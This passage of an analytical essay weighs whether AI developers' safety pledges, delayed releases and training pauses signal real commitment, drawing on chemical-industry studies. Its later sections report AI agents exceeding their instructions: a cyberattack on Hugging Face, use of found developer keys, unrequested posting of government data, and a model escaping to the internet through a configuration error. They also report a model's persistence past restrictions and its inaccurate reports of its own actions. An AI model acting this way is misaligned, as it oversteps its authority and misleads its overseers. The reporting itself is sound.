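The individual requirements follow a similar pattern at the extremes. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises them. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

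But cost explains only part of the results. Eight companies showed no evidence of rewarding people who report flaws, although bounties are cheap for a large company and work better when people know about them. Anthropic scored zero on the promise to help address society's greatest challenges, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Neither promise would have been a serious burden. Companies may have overlooked these items or done something the researchers didn't count.

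The average for red-teaming is low because the signatories include companies that don't compete at the frontier, such as Adobe and IBM, which both scored zero. The four frontier developers averaged 83%. The highest score in the table, for marking AI-generated content, is inflated. Fourteen companies got full marks, many of them because they made no audio or images to mark. The eight companies whose models do generate audio or images averaged 84%.

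Companies may have scored poorly on weight security partly because they kept their defences secret, since publishing the details could help a thief. Meta, which scored zero, also had less to protect because it was releasing the weights of its main models for anyone to download. The study found the least documentation for weight security, the companies' most expensive promise, but it can't establish that they kept that promise less often than the others.

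A developer can score highly while doing things that work against a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They gave such credit because terms like "protect children" were too vague to support a stricter test.

The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Members might care more about safety, or they might just have larger policy departments, which write the kind of documents the researchers were looking for. Apple's score shows that money alone wasn't enough for a high score, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

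Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish progress reports, partly to clarify whether the companies did anything differently because of their promises. Only new spending could be evidence of commitment, and such reports would help to separate it from things a company would have done anyway.

### The Seoul promises

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the Seoul agreement. The sixteen original signatories reaffirmed the practices in the White House list and promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In its framework, each company had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and state what it would do if a model exceeded it.

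Writing a safety framework might occupy a small team for a few months. The text also contains a promise that could be enormously expensive: a company must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This promise is an example of "tying hands", because the company bears the cost only if it builds a model that dangerous. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, so it has some control over whether it ever bears that cost. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Some developers have since altered their pledges to pause.

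METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a tally of the published frameworks. As of December 2025, the original sixteen companies had done the following:

- Ten had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.
- IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, had published nothing that METR counted.

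Magic and Nvidia published the other two of the twelve frameworks. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, had made the promise but not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek don't appear in the tally, so they had no Seoul promise to keep.

All five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a framework, so publication does not distinguish among them. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the commitment to publish one but had not done so. This difference is a poor way to rank the companies' motives, because a smaller company has fewer people to write such documents, and one whose models trail the frontier may think that severe risks are years away.

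The frameworks' contents vary more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to determine later whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice in its competitors' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Copying the text would cost almost nothing, so the companies must have another reason not to do it. They may disagree about what works or expect a precise promise to cost them more later. A developer that names the test result that would stop a release restricts itself more than one that promises to consider appropriate measures, so precise wording is better evidence of commitment than publication.

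### Late and disputed documents

Several developers have failed, or arguably failed, to keep promises that would have taken little money or effort to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, and published one about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. The White House commitments require a report for each significant public release of a model they cover but set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept its word. Critics could answer that a report is most useful when people start using a model, and that the public was already using this one.

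xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that date without publicly explaining why, and published the framework in August. The breach is clearer than Google's because xAI had set the deadline itself.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards because the company had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. If the group was right, OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines under Senate Bill 53.

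A company may break a promise because of bad faith, disorganisation or a genuine disagreement about what the promise means. Only bad faith directly reflects the company's motives. Disorganisation still matters because a company that loses track of a report may also lose track of a safeguard. A disagreement over wording is weak evidence against the company unless it chose the vague words deliberately or habitually picks the reading that is easiest to satisfy.

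How a company responds when someone points out the lapse can help distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example, breaking an easy-to-keep promise lowered the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 30% to about 18%. Suppose that 90% of committed developers then correct the lapse within two months, compared with 60% of opportunistic ones. A correction in that time would raise the estimate to 24%, while no correction would lower it to 5%. The correction recovers only part of the loss because opportunistic developers also fix easy problems when journalists start asking about them.

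Outsiders learn less about any one company from a promise that nearly every company fails to keep. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to months before. Four companies are too few for firm conclusions, but three failures suggest that the agreement was vague or harder to carry out than it looked. In that case, the company that did give access would deserve more credit than the other three would deserve blame.

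### When the law requires the same conduct

Governments have begun to turn these promises into legal duties. Under California's Senate Bill 53, according to the National Law Review, a company's framework must cover how it secures unreleased model weights and governs internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements.

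New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a convenient way to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature is weak evidence of commitment because it makes a company's legal position easier. A refusal is also hard to interpret because a company may object to the code's copyright chapter for reasons unrelated to safety.

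A $1 million fine is tiny for a company with $20 billion in revenue. It can still change behaviour because complying also costs little, especially for a company that already has a framework, and a violation could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The law therefore improves conduct on average but makes compliance weaker evidence that a developer is trustworthy.

Suppose that, without a law, 95% of committed developers and 60% of opportunistic ones would publish a proper framework. Publication would then raise the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 30% to about 40%. If a law increased those rates to 99% and 97%, the estimate would stay at about 30% after publication. The public would be safer, assuming the frameworks work, but would know less about which developers could be trusted without a law.

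A breach would also be weaker evidence of a developer's motives under the law. Before the law, a missing framework would reduce the estimated probability that a developer is trustworthy to 5%, because opportunistic developers are eight times as likely as trustworthy ones not to publish one. Under the law they are only three times as likely, and the estimate would fall to 12.5%. Most of the opportunists who would have skipped the framework now publish it, so a larger share of the remaining breaches are mistakes. Open defiance of the law would be stronger evidence, because the company would be accepting fines to avoid a duty that costs little.

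Legal duties can still make other evidence more useful. If every car maker must submit its cars to a crash test, buyers learn nothing from a maker's participation, but they learn a lot from the scores. Similarly, a mandatory report can contain test results that distinguish developers, and penalties for false statements give outsiders more reason to believe those results. Developers can also do more than the law requires, and those it doesn't cover can choose to meet the same standard.

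Senate Bill 53 also makes a company's own framework enforceable. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, any developer's lawyers could reasonably recommend vaguer wording. A developer that keeps its wording precise now accepts a legal risk it could have avoided, so precision is somewhat better evidence of commitment than it was when nobody could enforce the framework. But even committed developers may follow their lawyers' advice, which would leave the public with less to check.

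### What happened in the chemical industry

Nobody has yet measured how AI developers would have behaved without signing these agreements. Researchers have attempted that comparison for the chemical industry. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress, as AI developers do under the Seoul agreement. No outside auditor had to check their reports, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

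*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted official data on toxic emissions by how dangerous each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other firms did.

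The second result is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data therefore provide no evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, so an outsider who looked only at the members' progress could have mistaken that trend for the effect of their promise.

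King and Lenox describe how such a programme can act as a smokescreen. Without it, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders identify the worst polluters. A shared code makes the firms look alike. It can also protect a careless firm after an accident, because the firm can point out that it followed accepted practice. AI developers gain similar protection when they all publish frameworks with the same headings.

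Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later dealt more directly with the problem that members and non-members differ, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join without changing anything at its plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

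The size of that estimate depends on the method. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and only some of its analyses showed an increase in air pollution, of 7% to 9%. Both versions of the paper found that membership did not make plants cleaner.

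Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, by an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A plausible reason for the different results on accidents and pollution is that an explosion damages the firm's own property and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. An AI developer may similarly follow the parts of its framework that prevent embarrassing product failures and neglect the parts that mainly protect people who will never be its customers.

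### An audited standard

The record is better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management from 1996. A plant has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. It can declare that it meets the standard, but most of the credibility comes from certification by an outside auditor, with further audits each year. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a 2005 study by Potoski and Prakash, puts the initial cost at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave them a figure of about $1 million for a large plant.

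Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American plants with more than 3,500 others subject to the same clean-air laws. They used each plant's past violations, inspections, size and location to estimate how likely it was to seek certification. They then compared how much time the plants spent violating those laws in 2000 and 2001, and estimated that certification reduced this time by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

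Most of that effect comes from the statistical adjustment. Certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The larger figure depends on the assumption that certified plants would otherwise have done worse than the rest, which is plausible but hard to check. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) also found that certified plants polluted less on average.

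Plants that had broken the rules about half the time were the most likely to seek certification, while plants that always obeyed and plants that never did were both less likely. A certificate was therefore a poor guide to how well a plant had behaved before, even if certification improved its behaviour afterwards. Similarly, an AI framework with outside audits might make a developer safer without showing that the developer already cared about safety.

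Even a costly certificate would lose much of its value as a signal if every plant had one. Potoski and Prakash argue that universal membership in a voluntary programme does little to distinguish the members that care most. Only 4% of the plants in their sample had ISO 14001 certification. By the end of 2025, all of the largest American AI developers had safety frameworks.

### How far the comparison holds

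The contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 suggests that audits matter but does not isolate their effect. The studies measured pollution under Responsible Care and compliance with the law under ISO 14001, and the two programmes differed in many other ways. Potoski and Prakash offer the outside audits as a likely explanation for their result but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it.

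Researchers in both literatures also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Chemical plants must report their emissions to the government each year, and hundreds of firms stayed outside Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with non-members. AI has no equivalent measure of how much danger a model adds, and too few frontier developers for the same statistical methods. A plant also pollutes a little every day, while the worst harms that AI frameworks address may never have happened before, so a developer with inadequate safeguards could have a clean record until the first disaster.

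The small number of frontier developers could make self-regulation easier. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which they suggest was more successful because it dealt with fewer companies, its members competed less, and a federal regulator backed it. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete more than the institute's members did, and AI regulators are less powerful so far. The nuclear regulator once ordered a plant to shut down after the institute shared its assessment, whereas the penalty for ignoring a safety framework in California is a fine.

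## Models withheld from general release: Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales for as long as it waits. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET report on costly signals in AI, examines one such delay. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it mainly for policymakers. Its three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of democratic values in AI, and companies' release of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

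### Claude and the GPT-4 system card

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Microsoft and Google rushed to release their own chatbots. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

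The CSET researchers treated Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost, which grew as the company waited. They argued that by holding Claude back until a competitor had released something similar, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked.

OpenAI's signal was the GPT-4 system card, a long document about the risks testers found in the model and what OpenAI had done about them. Publishing it put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since it gave critics a list of the model's faults. The CSET researchers judged that it did little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. Publishing a system card also requires so little sacrifice that an opportunistic developer would do it too.

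Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI while praising a competitor, and that it did harm while a US regulator was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work on how outsiders can judge the intentions of states and companies. Altman's complaint was about her duty to OpenAI, so it has no bearing on whether Claude's delay was the better signal.

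A better objection is that OpenAI also waited. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it.

Anthropic also probably expected to lose much less by waiting than it now appears to have lost. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so in mid-2022 Anthropic had little reason to think it was giving up a huge market. Some of its investors were also unusually likely to approve of caution. They included prominent funders from effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI safety one of the most important causes, according to a profile by The Information, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 (2026) as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*. An opportunistic start-up with patient investors and no proof of demand might therefore have waited too.

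### How Anthropic released Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic held back a much more valuable product. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an early version became available to Anthropic's staff on February 24. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. This ability is useful both to people who defend software and to criminals. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to a limited group of organisations, and only for cybersecurity work.

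Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, did not require it to withhold Mythos from general release, so the decision went beyond its written commitments. It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the promises it had made. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical forum post, argues that the same policy required the company to publish an analysis of the model's risks earlier than it did.

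According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven other organisations joined the project at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others. The price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, so partners could do a lot of work before paying anything. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced about 150 more partners and reported that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

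On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 40% of the earlier price. Anthropic (2026) had trained a new model rather than just adding safeguards to Mythos Preview. It offered the model to everyone as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners as Mythos 5. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview. The company has continued to reserve the less restricted form for vetted organisations, most recently with *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

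The safeguards Anthropic had been waiting for are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders who were offered bounties spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

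Anthropic's statements about its readiness changed quickly. On May 28 it reported "swift progress" on the safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed the kind of safeguards it needed. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough for a general release. Its assessment likely changed because it settled for less precision. On June 2 it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and on June 9 it admitted that it had accepted overly broad ones to release Fable sooner. This choice saved Anthropic further delay but shifted some of the burden to biologists and security researchers who had harmless questions.

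### What the delay cost

Dario Amodei counts the delay as the 15 weeks from February, when Anthropic first had the model, to June. That includes time any developer would need between first using a model internally and selling it. The delay was nine weeks if Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos on April 7, or about five if it would have needed another month to test the model and find enough servers.

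The technology news site The Information put Anthropic's annualised sales at $19 billion at the end of February. Sales had passed $47 billion by the June release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. A reasonable average is $33 billion for the whole period and $40 billion from April onwards.

Nobody outside the company knows how much a general release would have added to these sales, so the table uses 5%, 15% and 30% for its low, middle and high cases. It also subtracts income from partners. The low and middle cases assume that 50 partners each spent $2 million beyond their free credits, and the high case assumes that they never used up the credits.

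| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Average annualised sales | $40bn | $40bn | $33bn |
| Anthropic's sales during the delay | $3.8bn | $6.9bn | $9.5bn |
| Extra sales from a general release | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Sales forgone | $0.2bn | $1.0bn | $2.9bn |
| Income from partners | $0.1bn | $0.1bn | $0 |
| Net revenue forgone | $0.1bn | $0.9bn | $2.9bn |

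The loss in profit would be smaller, because Anthropic would have had to pay for the computing power to serve the extra customers.

The high figure is probably an overestimate. Annualised sales grew by about $28 billion between the end of February and May, while Anthropic was withholding the model. They grew by roughly another $23 billion by early August, to the $70 billion reported by 凤凰网. Fable 5 was on sale for about half of that second period, and growth did not visibly speed up, though a shortage of servers could have hidden some of the demand.

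Anthropic also gave up some of its lead over competitors. Constantin reported that Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic's own forecasts and later events make this plausible. On June 2 the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October it said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A nine-week delay used up about a third of the time in which Anthropic could have sold the best model on the market if the lead lasted six months from April 7, or about a sixth if it lasted a year.

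Anthropic lost more in sales than in technical advantage, though. Its staff had been using the model since February, while most competitors could not study its answers. Google and Microsoft had access as partners, but only for cybersecurity work.

### Computing power

The best-documented rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. The company called the model very expensive to serve in a draft blog post it accidentally made public, and said the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The Information, which reported the draft, also found that Claude was becoming less reliable because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand.

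Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, argues that a wide release would have taken computing power from products customers were already using. The June release fits this account. The new model cost customers much less, which suggests it was cheaper to run. Anthropic also planned to include it in subscription plans for only two weeks, and to restore it once the company had enough capacity.

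An Anthropic spokesperson denied a computing shortage, saying "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the spokesperson was responding to a dispute over adding more partners, which would take far less computing power than serving the public.

A better argument against this explanation is that Anthropic could have sold Mythos in April to any customer willing to pay per token, and raised the price until demand matched its capacity. A shortage explains keeping an expensive model out of subscription plans, but not turning away customers who would have paid $125 per million tokens.

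The shortage does make the sacrifice smaller. If every dollar of Mythos sales would have displaced 70 cents of other sales because the two models shared servers, the net revenue forgone in the middle case would fall from $0.9 billion to about $0.3 billion.

### Copying, lawsuits and publicity

Thompson's second explanation is that Anthropic wanted to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, so Anthropic may have been waiting partly for protection against copying. It kept selling its other models despite the same threat, though it had more to protect with Mythos. An opportunistic developer would have valued that protection as much as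 a trustworthy one.

Anthropic may also have feared being blamed for an attack. Suppose there was a 2% chance that criminals would use an unprotected Mythos for an attack that cost the company $20 billion in damages, lost customers and market value. Avoiding that risk would be worth $0.4 billion to any developer, almost half of the middle estimate. The threat would have come mainly from victims and customers rather than regulators. Anthropic's safety framework allowed the release, so releasing the model would not in itself have broken the promises that California's Senate Bill 53 makes enforceable.

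The value of the publicity is harder to estimate. Thompson accused Anthropic of using disaster as a marketing tool. Three days after the announcement, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding the model could pay off in the long run for Anthropic, which was then valued at about $380 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sureka reported for the website Traders Union that its valuation had reached $965 billion by June. Most of that rise surely reflects growth in sales. But if withholding Mythos accounted for just 0.2% of the rise, it was worth about $1.2 billion to shareholders, more than the middle estimate of its cost.

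Anthropic would also have attracted attention by releasing its best model normally, so only the additional publicity from withholding it counts. The danger also seems to have been real. Partners found thousands of serious flaws, and Thompson, after trying Fable 5, accepted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the cautious release might have been justified. This counts against the charge that Anthropic made up the danger to get attention, although an opportunistic company can also benefit from a true warning.

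### Pressure from the government

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration was seeking wider access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of April, however, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 organisations access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The plan included 70 additional companies, and the White House objected on grounds of computing power and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

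This opposition cannot explain the decision of April 7, which came three weeks earlier, but it may explain some of the delay that followed. Officials who objected to giving 120 selected organisations access would probably have objected to selling the same model to everyone. Their opposition became public about six weeks before the June release, so up to two-thirds of the nine-week delay could have been forced. But the reported objection was to the number of partners, and officials might not have objected to a public version with safeguards.

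The government imposed formal restrictions only after the general release. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. Its other models remained available.

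Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, and the department withdrew it on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening period as work to ensure that the model was aligned with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

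The order caused none of the delay between February and June, because it came after Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The 18 days of lost sales are also not evidence of Anthropic's motives, since any developer would have had to obey. If Anthropic had foreseen such an order, it would have had a selfish reason to spend longer on its safeguards.

### Limited releases by other developers

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A restricted launch of GPT-5.6 would be weaker evidence of its developer's motives than the restricted launch of Mythos, though the two would look much the same from outside. A developer that complies with such a request may only be avoiding a formal order, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos before any reported request to do so.

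Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that OpenAI also has a programme that gives selected users access to more capable models. Screening customers before giving them access to the riskiest abilities can evidently make business sense for more than one company. It lets a developer sell to security firms at a high price while reducing the chance of a scandal.

Google DeepMind initially opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in October 2026. Caution, a shortage of servers or an ordinary product trial would explain this equally well, so the limited release on its own is very weak evidence about the company's motives.

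### Whether an opportunist would have waited

In the middle case, an opportunistic developer could plausibly have broken even by withholding Mythos. Avoiding an attack would have been worth $0.4 billion in the earlier example, and half of the publicity effect would have been worth another $0.6 billion. This $1 billion total would slightly exceed the $0.9 billion in lost revenue, even without counting protection against copying or better relations with the government. If withholding the model cost close to $2.9 billion and the publicity was worth little, an opportunist would have released it.

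Mowshowitz takes a similar middle position on the safety decisions Amodei cites, including this delay. He accepts that they required substantial sacrifices and does not regard any of them as a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

A fair guess is that an opportunistic developer in Anthropic's position would have withheld the model about half the time, and a committed one 90% of the time. That likelihood ratio of 1.8 would raise the estimated probability that the developer is committed from 30% to 44%. The probability would rise only to 36% if an opportunist would have withheld the model 70% of the time, but to 52% if that figure were 35%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing the sales forecasts and server plans its executives had in early April.

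These figures concern the risk of outsiders misusing a model. Anthropic sacrificed much less to address the risk that Mythos itself might cause damage. Before giving staff wide access in February, it held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour, to guard against harm to its internal systems. Early versions still took some troubling actions after the review. Even an opportunistic developer would accept a day's delay to protect its own computers.

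## Paused training and a cancelled model at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and cancelled the release of one called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. Both companies acted partly because they had doubts about how their own models would behave, whereas Anthropic had earlier withheld Mythos mainly because of what criminals might do with it. The later decisions are therefore more direct evidence of what a developer would sacrifice to keep control of its own systems.

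### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by searching websites and running programs. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company first halted development in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack that its own agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In late September, Sam Altman still called the attack the most severe event OpenAI had seen.

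The second pause began on Friday, September 25. OpenAI disclosed that day that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later, it said it had stopped training its latest models. In one incident, agents found developer keys that let software access Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

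Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September pause to a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet that month. The two accounts are compatible, because the incidents on government websites dated from the summer and the newer breach may have been the immediate cause. OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier model training by the time it resumed work on October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, and these changes fit the newer breach.

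After a four-week pause, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and its staff resumed using its most advanced models. A company that stops using its best models internally gives up more than one that only delays a product, because its researchers lose their best research tool.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, three days into the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

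Training a model to overcome obstacles can make it treat a restriction as one more obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a file that the agent has no permission to edit. A model that gives up easily will stop and say so. A more persistent model may look for another way to do the job. It could usefully ask a colleague for help, but it could also use the colleague's password, which would be alarming.

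OpenAI was also concerned about whether the model told users the truth about what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said that accurate reporting includes admitting which actions the agent could not complete. When an agent breaks a rule, its user has a chance to repair the damage only if the agent accurately reports what it did. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the standards the model had failed to meet.

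The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision a delay, while the Otago Daily Times called it a cancellation in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI dropped one version of the model but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers experienced a delay of between five and nine weeks.

### What OpenAI gave up

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The name GPT-6.1 suggests an update rather than a new generation, so the table uses a lower figure for extra sales than the Mythos estimate did.

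| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 9 weeks |
| OpenAI's sales during the delay | $4.8bn | $6.7bn | $8.7bn |
| Extra sales from GPT-6.1 Astra | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Sales forgone | $0.1bn | $0.3bn | $0.9bn |

OpenAI's flat revenue may be a cost of caution. Anthropic's annualised sales were $81 billion at the end of October, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, up from $70 billion in early August, or about 5% growth a month. If OpenAI had grown as fast in October and November, it would have sold about $0.4 billion more over the two months, close to the middle estimate.

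But the missing growth has other possible causes. Customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google because they preferred products already on sale, or hesitated to give OpenAI's agents access to their systems after the attack on Hugging Face. Revenue lost to that hesitation would be a cost of the misbehaviour, not of OpenAI's response to it. Changes in prices or subscription plans could also have affected revenue. Two months of flat revenue aren't enough to separate these effects, and an outsider would need to know how many customers had been waiting for GPT-6.1.

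The four-week training pause may have been a greater sacrifice than the cancelled release. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI was three months ahead or behind at some task, four weeks without progress would change that gap by about a third. The true loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the idle computers to serve customers or run other experiments, and its staff could prepare the next round of training.

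The company also faced weak demand from investors. It was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from targets of $30 billion and $1.4 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). A long pause is especially harmful to a company that needs money, but another attack by its own agents would harm it more.

### Whether OpenAI had a choice

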